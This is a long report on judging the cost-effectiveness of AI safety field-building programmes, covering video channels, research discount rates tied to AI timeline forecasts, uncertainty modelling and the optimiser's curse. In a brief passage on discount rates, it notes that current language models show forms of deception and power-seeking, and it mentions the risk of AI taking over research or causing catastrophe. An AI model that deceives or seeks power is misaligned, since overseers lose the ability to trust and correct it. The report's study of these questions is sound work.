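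Miles then corrected the figures for his videos. Abramovitch had assumed a cost of $1 million, at $100,000 a year for ten years, and had counted 31.6 million viewer-minutes. Miles put his total grants at about $300,000 and his viewing at 121 to 144 million minutes, including his videos for Computerphile, another YouTube channel. Correcting only the minutes raises his result from 32 viewer-minutes per dollar to between 121 and 144. Using his cost figure as well raises it to between 400 and 480, above every channel in the table. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include years of unpaid work. Neither cost figure includes what Computerphile spent on making its videos.

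Rational Animations has the most views but ranks eighth, with or without the weights, because it has spent about $4.4 million. Abramovitch says this is more than all the other channels combined. Trazzi thought the ranking undervalued the channel's production quality and that rating its audience a third as good as Miles's was too harsh. Tripling its audience weight would still leave its score below half of Miles's original score.

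Creators and evaluators can disagree about weights by an order of magnitude. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's YouTube channel a combined weight of 0.2, and Trazzi gave it 2.7. Trazzi had first rated the fidelity of his TikTok clips at 0.9 and halved it after another commenter challenged him. Drew Spartz, who runs AI Species, suggested advertising rates as a more objective measure of a channel's influence on its viewers. He estimated that long videos earn $3 to $10 per 1,000 views, and short ones a tenth to a hundredth of that. But advertisers pay to reach likely buyers, who may not be the people most likely to take up AI safety research.

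A commenter on Manifund's copy proposed using Anthropic's videos as the reference instead of Miles's. If the evaluator's judgements are consistent, this would multiply every fidelity weight by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged.

### Watching and acting

Minutes watched are an odd goal for a funder who wants researchers or political pressure. Dickens argued that a viewer's hundredth minute probably matters far less than the first. Another commenter would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than four million watch for an hour. Abramovitch was unsure about that choice, but fairly sure he would prefer the hour if five or six million people watched it. He therefore values an hour's viewing at least as much as 17 to 20 two-minute viewings. Counting every minute equally would make it 30, but he considered this discount for length small enough to ignore.

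Trazzi made a more basic objection, that the measure should count what viewers do. His example is Siliconversations, a small channel that worked with the campaign group ControlAI on a video asking viewers to email their political representatives. The video had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, a rate of at least 2.5%. A video that Rational Animations made with ControlAI had 1.4 million views and would score much higher on viewer-minutes, but as Trazzi understood it, that video produced far fewer emails.

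Trazzi proposed replacing minutes with the number of successful calls to action per view and adding weights for originality and for whether a type of video is neglected. He also suggested comparing channels only with others of the same kind, since a technical podcast and an introductory clip serve different purposes. His measure would favour videos that ask for something quick because, as Trazzi pointed out, an email takes seconds, while a career change may follow years of watching.

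Abramovitch agreed that the aim was career changes, protests and letters. He defended minutes as a rough proxy for engagement, because people rarely act on a clip of under a minute and often change career only after one to three years of exposure. He therefore planned to weight books and articles more heavily than video. Nobody in the exchange had data on how many minutes it takes to change a career.

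The Existential Risk Observatory, which works mainly through newspapers and magazines, surveyed people before and after they saw its material. Its founder reported in the discussion that on average 22% came to see AI as an existential risk and still did later. Applying that rate to its readership gives about 1.8 million people, though the founder warned that the readership figures, mostly based on circulation, may be too high. The survey is stronger evidence of an effect than watch time, but someone can become worried about AI without acting on it.

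Liron Shapira of Doom Debates argued that ranking channels on past results penalises new ones, which spend money early and gain viewers later. Abramovitch declined to include expected growth because every creator would argue that their channel was about to grow. A donor choosing whom to fund next still needs some estimate of growth, and Abramovitch and Chen accept that their figures are averages, not marginal ones.

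### Later figures from 80,000 Hours

In December 2025, 80,000 Hours published the costs and results of its first two long videos for AI in Context. The first was about *AI 2027*, a scenario of how advanced AI might develop, and the second was about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok.

| | *AI 2027* video | Grok video |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, including staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
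| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| Reported cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

In Abramovitch's unit, before weighting, the first video produced about 525 minutes of viewing per dollar and the second about 145, although the same team made both in the same style and with similar budgets. A channel's average is therefore a poor guide to its next video. The share watched was close to the 33% that Abramovitch had assumed, but Trazzi says that his most-viewed podcasts average only 12%. For long podcasts without real data, the assumption may overstate viewing by a factor of about three.

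80,000 Hours also estimated that an hour spent watching its videos is worth between a third and a 300th of an hour spent reading its website. It thinks video viewers are less engaged and less likely to be the people it wants to reach, but also less likely to have found 80,000 Hours in any other way. At a third, the equivalent of a reading hour cost $0.33 through the first video and $1.17 through the second. At a 300th, it cost $33 and $117. 80,000 Hours considers even the pessimistic figures competitive with its other programmes, but it has no good data on who is watching or whether they change what they do.

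One way to compare a video with a training programme is to calculate how many new researchers the video would have to produce to match the programme's cost per researcher. Holton and Yagudin's middle estimates for AI Safety Camp were $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. To match that, the *AI 2027* video would need to bring 5 to 13 extra people into the field, or one for every 0.7 to 1.7 million views. This is plausible, but it would be practically impossible to check by surveying viewers.

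Funders can use these figures before such questions are settled. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* opens its case for training 20 new creators full-time for three months with an estimate of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. The ranking includes only channels that survived long enough for people to name them, and one commenter pointed out that valuing video as a whole means counting the efforts that collapsed too. New creators also have to learn how YouTube recommends videos, find editors and write scripts that hold an audience. Most of the 20 will probably fall well short of 120 viewer-minutes per dollar, so the fellowship's return depends on whether it produces one or two channels as successful as AI in Context.

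## When the research happens: discount rates and AI timelines

A programme's participants do most of their research years after it ends, and a year of research in 2034 may be worth less than a year in 2027. Modellers allow for this with a research discount rate, the rate at which a year of research loses value for each year it is delayed. One reason to discount is that early work matters more because a young field is neglected. The other is that research may come too late, after AI has already caused a catastrophe or taken over the research.

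### The case for 20% a year

The Center for AI Safety bases its 20% discount rate mainly on how neglected the research is. New topics in machine learning often grow exponentially at first. One more good researcher matters far more to a topic with three people than to one with 300, and the first few can influence the direction of everyone who follows. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* gives the example of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models compute their answers, which the Center thinks might now have 20% more researchers if it had started a year earlier. The Center also considers 30% plausible and says that expecting advanced AI sooner would raise the rate.

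The example supports a discount rate slightly below 20%. If a year's head start makes a field 1.2 times as large, a year's delay leaves it 83% as large (1 ÷ 1.2), a loss of 17%. Ryan Kidd's estimate that the number of working researchers grows by a factor of 1.25 a year gives 20%, if each person's influence is inversely proportional to the field's size. But a newcomer to an established topic does little to bring its growth forward, so the argument fits founders of new topics better than most fellowship graduates.

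Others think the most useful safety work needs more advanced models and better concepts than exist today. The Center replies that developers will probably build advanced AI from the same kind of system as today's language models, which already show forms of deception and power-seeking. It also argues that tests of dangerous abilities will stay useful even if the technology changes. In 2023, however, it accepted that research on deception would become more relevant once AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, were established. Agents are now established, which supports the view that some safety work is more useful when models are more advanced.

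The two views give very different results. At a discount rate of 20% a year, research done eight years from now, roughly when an undergraduate might finish a PhD, is worth 0.17 (0.8^8) times as much as research done now, so one year of research now equals about six years then. If research instead becomes 20% more valuable each year, one year now equals only 0.23 of a year then.

### What a career is worth today

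At a discount rate r, a career that runs from year s to year T is worth this many years of research done today:

[(1 − r)^s − (1 − r)^T] ÷ −ln(1 − r)

At a 20% discount rate, the divisor is 0.223, so an endless career that starts now is worth 1 ÷ 0.223, or about 4.5 years. One that starts in six years is worth about 1.2 years. Joel Becker pointed out to Sam Holton a limit of 5 years for a career starting now, which comes from adding up whole years, each valued at its start.

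The table compares a fellow who starts research in six months with a student who starts in six years, again with endless careers.

| Discount rate | Fellow | Student | Fellow ÷ student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 0.33 | 7.1 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.02 | 45 |

The last column also gives the most a donor should pay for a new fellow, as a multiple of the cost of a new student. If a fellowship costs five times as much per newcomer as a student course, the better buy changes from the course at a 20% discount rate to the fellowship at 30%.

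A steady rate suits a gradual loss of value, but some people expect newcomers' research to stop mattering after a deadline. If that deadline is three years away, the fellow's career counts only from month six to year three and is worth (0.894 − 0.512) ÷ 0.223, or about 1.7 years. The student contributes nothing. A donor who thinks research gets 20% more valuable each year would credit the fellow with 3.5 years and the student with nothing. With a deadline this close, people who disagree about the discount rate can still agree about which programme to fund.

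Few donors are certain of a date. A donor might give a 50% chance to a deadline in one year, 25% to one in three years, and 25% to no deadline. For this donor, the fellow is worth about 1.6 years and the student 0.3. About 60% of the fellow's value comes from the 25% chance of no deadline, which a donor who plans only for the early deadline ignores.

### Which programmes gain

The discount rate greatly changes the scores of the Center's student programmes but has little effect on their ranking, because most of them produce researchers at about the same time. The exception is the student group, which ranks first at very high rates and joint last at very low ones because some of its members are PhD students who are already doing research.

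The choice of discount rate matters more when a donor compares students with professionals. At 20%, the Center's undergraduate stipends score 340 QARYs per million dollars, and its trojan-detection contest, which drew working researchers, scores 390. Stipend recipients do their research later, so a slightly lower rate would probably put the stipends ahead.

The Center's weights, 0.1 for a PhD student and 0.67 for someone who has finished a PhD, can also be used to compare undergraduates with PhD students. The table applies them to a PhD student who will finish in two years and an undergraduate who will start a PhD in two years and finish in eight. It assumes that both stay in research until year 60 and are always equally productive.

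| Assumption | PhD student | Undergraduate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 39 | 35 | 1.1 |
| 20% a year | 2.1 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| 20% a year, and nothing counts after three years | 0.55 | 0.06 | 9.5 |

If the deadline is three years away, the PhD student has one year left after graduating, while the undergraduate has only one year as a new PhD student.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The main new evidence on timing is an 11-week study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, of how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that Anthropic's models' benchmark results had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the next year, but cautioned that AI could not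 yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, shortened its forecasts five days later. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, because AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, the group had put the chance of this at less than 4% in its most aggressive forecast.

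They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Using their simpler methods, they estimate that the superhuman researcher will arrive between July 2027 and mid-2028. Using their full model, restricted to match METR's estimate, they get February 2027.

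A modeller can turn such a forecast into a discount rate by assuming that newcomers' research stops mattering on the day AI overtakes top experts, and that the risk of this stays constant. A 35% chance by the end of 2027 then implies a rate of about 31% a year, and a 65% chance implies about 60%. Combining these with the Center's 20% for neglect gives a full rate of between 45% and 68%. The fellow who starts in six months is worth 1.2 years at the lower rate and 0.5 at the higher, compared with 4.0 at 20%. The student who starts in six years is worth less than 0.05 years at either rate.

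#### Evidence for slower change

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports a more mixed view. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%, and that agents still struggle to plan experiments and judge research. In September, OpenAI was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

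Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such figures contradict the fast forecasts. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations from METR's benchmark predicted. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, while METR's new evidence comes only from Anthropic, so the two may be describing companies at different stages.

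Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but without a slowdown he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He says a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or would fail if things take longer.

The forecasts change quickly. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that the AI Futures Project had delayed its date for superintelligence to 2034. A few months later, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that one of its forecasters had moved the date by which they gave full automation of coding even odds from late 2029 to mid-2028. If the 2034 date also meant even odds, the same method would have valued the fellow at about 2.8 years in January, against 0.5 to 1.2 in November. The fellowship did not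 change between the two estimates. The milestones differ slightly, but most of the drop comes from the forecasters changing their minds.

### Researchers who direct AI

AI will do a growing share of the research well before any deadline, and a newcomer's value will depend on which parts are left to people. For example, a researcher might spend seven weeks of a ten-week project running experiments and three deciding what to test and interpreting the results. If AI runs the experiments and the researcher needs two weeks to check its work, the project takes five weeks and the researcher finishes twice as many projects. Someone who can only run experiments adds almost nothing. A model that gives every new researcher the same weight would undervalue the first person and overvalue the second.

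The researcher David Africa expects roughly this division. In March, Africa (2026) predicted in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI would do nearly all clearly specified technical work, such as running a standard set of tests on a new model, within six to twelve months. OpenAI's October figures fall well short of that, though the period runs until March 2027. Africa thinks the main bottleneck is turning vague worries about AI into precise questions, and that AI might double a person's output on that work but would not replace human judgement within 18 months. Africa advises funders to stop paying for people who mainly implement other people's ideas and to invest in senior researchers with good judgement.

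Employers gave a similar account in interviews that MATS Research conducted in late 2025. They still wanted people who could run experiments quickly, but within two to five years they expected less demand for junior technical work and more for research judgement and skill at directing AI systems. Most of the technical organisations expected people who create new research agendas to become more valuable within two years. John Teichman, who did the interviews, thought the previous report's predictions had been broadly right but had not formally checked them.

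The interviews also suggest that senior engineers used AI coding tools far more effectively than juniors, who often accepted badly designed code that somebody later had to rewrite. Agents' work needs close checking, but AI is taking over the tasks that used to teach juniors the judgement this requires. A fellowship that teaches this judgement could be worth more than before, and one that mainly teaches people to implement experiments is probably worth less.

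Directing AI also costs money. TechRadar reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of coding agents a day in October. Over 250 working days that is $600,000, more than the $500,000 that a year of a scientist's work costs in the Center's model. MATS's $8,000 a month for computing comes to about $370 per working day. If independent safety researchers come to need agents on OpenAI's scale, their later costs will far exceed the cost of training them.

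*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that AI will make most areas of capabilities research ten times faster before it does the same for most areas of safety research. If this is right, human safety researchers will stay useful for longer than capabilities researchers, but AI will also become dangerous before it gives them much help.

### How funders and programme leaders have responded

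*The case for AI safety capacity building work* was written by a member of the Coefficient Giving team that funds MATS, BlueDot Impact and university groups. Replying to a comment on the post, the staff member accepted that short timelines count somewhat against programmes for high school students. But they said many other people, including some university students, had gone from first getting involved to doing useful work in less than a year, so most field-building programmes still looked very good even on very short timelines.

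That reply describes the quick cases, but a model should use the average. Kairos estimates five to nine months for its strongest participants. At that pace, someone who joined a programme in December 2026 would do four to eight months of useful work before the end of 2027, while someone who needed 13 months would do none. If the deadline is 2029, both would have more than a year and a half, so the claim is much stronger.

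Coefficient Giving also has one team that works out what to do if AI transforms the world within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across timelines. In the discussion of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a staff member said that as they came to expect transformative AI sooner, they had moved towards filling critical gaps themselves. This involves strategy work and headhunting, which take far more staff time per dollar than assessing applications.

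80,000 Hours has changed its advice to experienced people. Luisa Rodriguez used to hedge when listeners asked whether to move into AI safety, but in *It's still up to us in 2027* she urges them to do it at once because 2027 may be the last year they can make a difference. Recruits with a decade of experience need less training than students, so they are the better target if she is right. If she is wrong, the losses include the work they leave, some of which she describes as saving children's lives.

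People can also change the deadline. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI. If a slowdown moved the deadline from three years to four, the fellow's 1.7 years would become 2.2, and everyone else working on safety would gain time too. A programme whose graduates helped win the extra year through policy work would get no QARYs for it.

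## How uncertain the estimates are

During 2026, forecasters changed their AI timelines enough to cut the estimated value of a new fellow's career by more than half. Timing is only one of the uncertain numbers that a model multiplies together, so a single result, such as 140 QARYs per million dollars for a student group, looks far more precise than it is.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Part of the uncertainty is sampling error, the effect of chance on a small cohort. If 9 of a fellowship's 15 fellows find jobs in AI safety, the placement rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 85%. If 90 of 150 do, the interval narrows to between 52% and 68%.

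Other inputs stay unknown however many people take part. Data on 1,500 alumni could give a fellowship's placement rate to within about 2.5 percentage points without showing how many of them would have entered the field anyway. Comparing fellows with near-miss applicants would help, but detecting even a 15-point effect takes about 170 people in each group. Nobody can yet observe how long this year's fellows will stay in research.

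People also disagree about what the research is worth. Two donors can agree on every fact about a fellow's career and still value it differently, because one thinks her topic will make AI safer and the other doesn't. A larger cohort would not settle this, and a modeller should not average these opinions as if they were measurements. If one donor gives a topic a relevance of 1 and another gives it 1,000, the average is about 500, which neither believes and which depends almost entirely on the higher figure. A separate result for each view would be more useful to both.

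### Carrying ranges through a model

The obvious way to get a range is to run the model once with every input at its lowest plausible value and once with every input at its highest. This exaggerates the uncertainty, because the inputs are unlikely all to be wrong in the same direction. Most modellers use Monte Carlo simulation instead:

1. Replace each uncertain input with a distribution, which gives the possible values and how likely each one is.
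2. Let a computer draw one value at random from each distribution and calculate the result.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Sort the results. The one in the middle is the median, and the middle 90% of them form a 90% interval.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, makes 150,000 draws from each input's distribution in its model for comparing charitable causes.

Squiggle is a small programming language for making estimates. When a modeller types two numbers with the word "to" between them, it creates a distribution with a 90% chance of a value between the two. The *Squiggle Functions Reference* describes this distribution as lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. A lognormal value is always above zero, and is as likely to be more than three times its median as less than a third of it. *Squigglepy*, written mainly by Peter Wildeford, brings the same features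 to Python. The Center for AI Safety thanked the makers of both tools when it published its models.

It is easy to overlook that *Squigglepy* treats a range as a 90% interval by default. Sam Holton estimated AI Safety Camp's conversion rate at 5% to 10%, but gave only a 70% chance that the true rate was in that range. Entering "0.05 to 0.10" would therefore overstate his confidence. If the distribution is lognormal, his 90% interval is about 4% to 12%. Modellers can also change the 90% to another figure.

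A lognormal distribution also rules out the possibility that a programme achieves nothing. For a conversion rate, it is safer to put separate distributions on p₁ and p₀ and subtract p₀ from p₁, which allows results of zero or below. *Squigglepy* also has a function that assigns a chosen probability to zero. A modeller who thinks there is a 20% chance that a bootcamp changes nobody's career can use it to include that chance, which lowers the average by a fifth.

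Building these models now takes little time or money. *Introducing Squiggle AI* (Gooen, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to write Squiggle code from a question in plain English. The tool cut the time Gooen needed to make a model from two or three hours to between 10 and 30 minutes, and a run cost at most $0.35. But Gooen found that its ranges were often highly overconfident, and that different runs often gave very different results. The tool used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. A newer language model would probably choose more sensible ranges, but it couldn't supply evidence on p₀ that no programme has published.

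### Five uncertain inputs

A hypothetical model multiplies five inputs, such as the conversion rate, career length, ability, relevance and the discount for time. Each input has a 90% interval running from a third of its median to three times its median, and the errors are independent. With every input at its median, the result is 50 QARYs per million dollars.

Setting all five inputs to their low or high values gives a range from 0.2 to about 12,000, a factor of 243 (3⁵) either way. But each input has only a 5% chance of being that low, so the chance that all five are is about 3 in 10 million. When the errors are independent and lognormal, the factor grows with the square root of the number of inputs:

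3^√5 ≈ 12

The 90% interval therefore runs from about 4 to 580 QARYs per million dollars, a factor of 12 either side of the central estimate. Knowing one of the five inputs exactly would only narrow that to a factor of 9 (3^√4).

The average result is about 150, three times the median. Each input can be much further above its median than below it, which makes its average about 1.25 times its median. Multiplying five such inputs makes the average result about 1.25⁵, or 3, times the median. A modeller who multiplies best guesses for the inputs will usually get something close to the median. A donor who funds many programmes should care about the average, because it determines how much research the grants produce in total.

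The average is also the less reliable of the two. In this example, the top 10% of draws supply 58% of it and the top 1% supply 20%. Few modellers have any evidence about cases that extreme, so the average depends heavily on the assumption that the distribution is lognormal. It also takes more draws to estimate accurately. With 1,000 draws, the simulated average will typically be off by about 9%, and with 150,000 it will be within about 1%. More draws reduce this simulation error but not the uncertainty about the inputs.

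#### When the errors go together

Errors are often correlated. An organiser who is optimistic about how many participants will change career is probably also optimistic about how long they will stay and how good their research will be. The table shows the effect of correlating the logarithms of every pair of the same five inputs.

| Correlation between inputs | 90% interval, either way | Average ÷ median |
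|---|---|---|
| 0 | Factor of 12 | 3 |
| 0.2 | Factor of 27 | 7 |
| 0.5 | Factor of 70 | 28 |
| 1 | Factor of 243 | 264 |

Even a weak correlation more than doubles the factor. Errors can also offset each other. If a programme is more selective than the modeller thought, its participants will be more able, but more of them would have entered the field anyway. *Squigglepy* can correlate inputs, but the modeller still has to guess how strong the correlation is.

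A donor can compare two programmes more precisely when their uncertain inputs are correlated. Suppose two bootcamps each have five uncertain inputs, and three of them, such as career length, relevance and the time discount, are the same for both. An error in a shared input changes both scores by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. Only the other four inputs, two for each bootcamp, affect the comparison, so the donor knows the ratio to within a factor of 9. If the modeller drew the shared inputs separately for each bootcamp, the ratio would appear uncertain by a factor of 32. The simulation should therefore draw each shared value once per run and use it for both programmes.

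### Long tails and small cohorts

In many programmes, a few participants account for most of the benefit, so one cohort's average is a poor guide to the next cohort's. If 1 participant in 50 produces 100 units of useful research and everyone else produces 1, the true average is about 3 per person. A cohort of 20 has a 67% chance of including no exceptional participants, and its average is then 1. If it includes at least one, its average is about 6 or higher, so no cohort of 20 can have an average close to 3.

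An organiser who redesigns the curriculum and sees the average rise from 1 to 6 has probably learned nothing about the curriculum. Reducing the typical error in the average to 20% would take about 540 participants, or 27 cohorts. 80,000 Hours had the same problem on a larger scale, when a single career change was enough to turn a year of growth into a year of decline.

The tail may also be longer than anyone has observed. If 1 participant in 1,000 produced 10,000 units, perhaps by founding an important organisation, the true average would rise from about 3 to 13 units per participant. A programme with 200 alumni would have an 82% chance of having had no such participant, in which case its records would understate its value by a factor of about four. Funders can't assume that every programme has this hidden benefit, because the records wouldn't show which ones do.

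### Averages of ratios

Averaging ratios is as misleading when costs are uncertain as when conversion rates are. Suppose a course produces 10 QARYs and is equally likely to cost $100,000 or $400,000. Two such courses, one at each price, would produce 20 QARYs for $500,000, or 40 per million dollars. Averaging their separate ratios, 100 and 25 QARYs per million, gives 62.5.

The lower figure is the right one for the donor. A modeller using Squiggle can easily get the wrong figure by dividing a distribution of benefits by a distribution of costs and taking the average. The Center for AI Safety avoids this mistake by dividing the expected benefit by the expected cost.

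### The Center for AI Safety's robustness tests

The Center tested its model of student programmes by changing some inputs, one group at a time, and recording how much the scores moved. It called these input changes shocks.

| Input | Size of the shock, up or down |
|---|---|
| Gap in value between research scientists and other researchers | Factor of 3.2 |
| Fixed costs other than labour | Factor of 3.2 |
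| Labour costs | Factor of 1.8 for fixed hours, 1.3 for wages |
| Chance that a graduate gets a research job | Factor of 1.3 |

Only one shock, to the gap in value between scientists and others, changed any programme's score by half an order of magnitude (a factor of 3.2) or more. The programme affected was the student group. The Center thinks this is because the group includes current PhD students, whose work becomes much more or less valuable when the gap changes. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* describes the results as surprisingly stable on a logarithmic scale.

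The Center's test results are less reassuring than they sound, because changing graduates' job prospects by a factor of 1.3 can hardly move a score by a factor of 3. If the true uncertainty about job prospects is a factor of 3 either way, the range tested covers only the middle third of the probability. The tests also change one input at a time, although several may be wrong together. Small changes matter when scores are close. The student group scores 140 and the grant to a scientist working on trojans scores 170, so a shift of a little over 20% in either score could reverse their order.

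The high score for undergraduate stipends depends on how much of the research the students would have done without the programme, and none of the four shocks varies that assumption.

The shocks also leave out research relevance, and switching between two plausible views of it can change a result by a factor of 1,000. If relevance replaces one of the five inputs in the earlier example and varies by a factor of 32 either way, which covers the same thousandfold range, the result is uncertain by a factor of about 60 either way. Knowing the other four inputs exactly would only reduce that factor to 32.

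Relying on opinions about the value of research topics is a problem mainly when comparing programmes that cover different topics. If one student group teaches interpretability and another teaches how to test models for dangerous abilities, a donor's opinion of the two topics could affect the comparison more than everything the modeller knows about budgets and careers.

### The optimiser's curse

Uncertainty also creates a bias when donors use estimates to rank programmes. Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) proved that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to do worse than estimated, even if the estimates themselves are unbiased. The top option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its estimate is too high.

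If three programmes are equally good and their estimates have independent errors, the highest estimate will be too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With 30 programmes, it will be too high by about two, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Real differences between the programmes reduce this bias, but more slowly than the paper first reported. If the true values of three programmes are one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average, not the 0.22 reported before Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation. In that case, the programme with the highest estimate is the best one only 73% of the time.

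Suppose 30 programmes each train 15 people and each have a true placement rate of 60%. By luck alone, the best of them will report a rate of about 84%. A funder who backs that programme expecting another 84% will probably be disappointed, and may wrongly conclude that the programme has got worse.

The optimiser's curse favours options with weak evidence most, because their estimates have more room to be far too high. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice between 30 charitable projects whose true effects all came from the same distribution. Half the projects were speculative, with errors in their estimates four times as large as the others'. A speculative project had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. A donor who ignored the speculative projects and chose the highest estimate among the rest saved nearly twice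 as many lives as one who chose the highest estimate overall.

#### Shrinking an estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to mix each estimate with a prior, which is what the donor would have expected before seeing the estimate:

corrected estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior

w = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)

The weight w falls from near 1 to near 0 as errors grow relative to the real differences between programmes. A donor might believe that programmes produce 50 QARYs per million dollars on average, with a standard deviation of 30. She is choosing between a fellowship that has tracked its rejected applicants and a video channel with no data on what viewers do.

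| | Estimate | Standard deviation of error | Weight on the estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 90 | 15 | 0.8 | 82 |
| Video channel | 140 | 60 | 0.2 | 68 |

The channel's estimate is more than 50% higher than the fellowship's, but the fellowship ranks first after the correction. In titotal's simulation, the same correction raised the share of correct choices between the two types of project from about 30% to 75%.

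The Center's scores range from 4.7 to 29,000, so it makes more sense to shrink their logarithms. The social at the NeurIPS conference has the highest score and some of the weakest evidence. If a donor thinks a typical programme scores 290, and that the error in the social's estimate is as large as the real differences between programmes, the weight w is 0.5. The corrected score is then halfway between 290 and 29,000 on a logarithmic scale, which is 2,900. This is a tenth of the original score but still well above the 170 for funding a scientist directly.

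The curse can also affect a model's inputs. The Center's hypothetical prize for work on power aversion scores 9,900, largely because the Center gives that topic a relevance of 100. A funder that designs a prize around its highest-rated topic has probably overrated that topic.

#### Limits of the correction

To use the formula, a donor has to know how much programmes' true effects vary and how large the estimation errors are. titotal points out that evaluators never see the true effects, so they can't measure either directly. In health, they can at least compare early estimates with later trials. AI safety field-building has no such record of predictions and results, so the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would be guesses.

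Shared errors weaken the optimiser's curse, because they move all the estimates together and don't help one programme overtake another. A donor who treats the errors as independent will therefore correct too much. Long tails can weaken or strengthen the curse. If a few programmes really are far better than the rest, the top estimate is more likely to belong to one of them, but a long tail in the errors makes it more likely that a programme ranks first by mistake. Estimates of field-building programmes probably have both kinds of long tail.

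According to titotal, the charity evaluator GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse and believes that its close scrutiny of charities already reduces it. GiveWell does discount weak evidence. For example, it multiplies the estimated effect of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence that deworming raises incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. titotal thinks that adding a full correction would count some of the same doubt twice, but he isn't fully convinced by GiveWell's defence, because two charities can receive equal scrutiny and still differ greatly in how uncertain their estimates are.

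### When a measurement is worth paying for

A donor can also pay to reduce the uncertainty before deciding. The expected benefit of doing so is called the value of information, which health economists routinely calculate. *OPENQALY* (2026) describes free modelling software that reports it alongside tornado plots, which show how much the result changes when each input changes. Even if an input changes the result a lot, measuring it has no value for the donor's decision unless the input could change what they should fund.

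Suppose a donor has $1 million to give to either a well-studied bootcamp or a new fellowship. The bootcamp produces 60 QARYs per million dollars. The fellowship is equally likely to produce 20 or 120, an average of 70, so she should choose it if she has to decide now. If she could first find out which figure was right, she would fund the fellowship at 120 and the bootcamp otherwise, which would raise her average to 90. She could therefore spend up to about $220,000 on finding out and still expect to do at least as well as by deciding now.

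A real study will sometimes give the wrong answer. If it is right 80% of the time, her average is 80 QARYs and she should pay at most $125,000 for it. If the bootcamp produced only 15 QARYs, even a perfect study would be worthless, because she would choose the fellowship whatever it found.

At a discount rate of 20% a year, delaying the grant by 18 months to follow a cohort would also reduce the 80 QARYs to about 57, fewer than she would get by funding the fellowship immediately. She would do better to fund it now and use the study to decide on the next grant, or to study past cohorts, whose alumni have already had time to find jobs.

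Estimates of AI Safety Camp's cost per new researcher differ by a factor of 65. But on the budget for its next edition, the camp would be slightly cheaper per researcher than a $53,000 study grant even at the lowest conversion rate in the outside assessment. Another survey of alumni therefore probably wouldn't change a donor's choice between the two. A comparison with rejected applicants might, because it could show that most of the apparent converts would have entered the field without the camp.

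A study's value grows with the amount of money that depends on it, while its cost stays about the same. Using the invented figures above, a study that was right 80% of the time would be worth up to $6.25 million to a donor allocating $50 million, the amount Coefficient Giving gave Kairos. Even if that value is 100 times too high, the study would be worth up to $62,500, about six times what AI Safety Camp paid for its assessment.

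## The case against quantifying, and the other evidence funders use

A funder deciding on a $50 million grant could justify spending tens of thousands of dollars on a better estimate of what a programme achieves. Several people who run or fund field-building programmes think the estimate would be worth much less than that, and some worry that it would do harm. Most of their objections apply more strongly to some parts of a model than to others.

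### Proxies that point the wrong way

Ryan Kidd of MATS would prefer an independent evaluation by a capable team to one by a programme or its funder, but he doubts that the team could measure what matters. Nobody can directly observe a fall in the risk of catastrophe, so an evaluator has to count something else, which can mislead. Kidd gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. AI safety researchers still disagree about whether the method is good or bad for safety. A fellowship whose alumni had invented it would score very well on placements and citations, even if the method had done harm.

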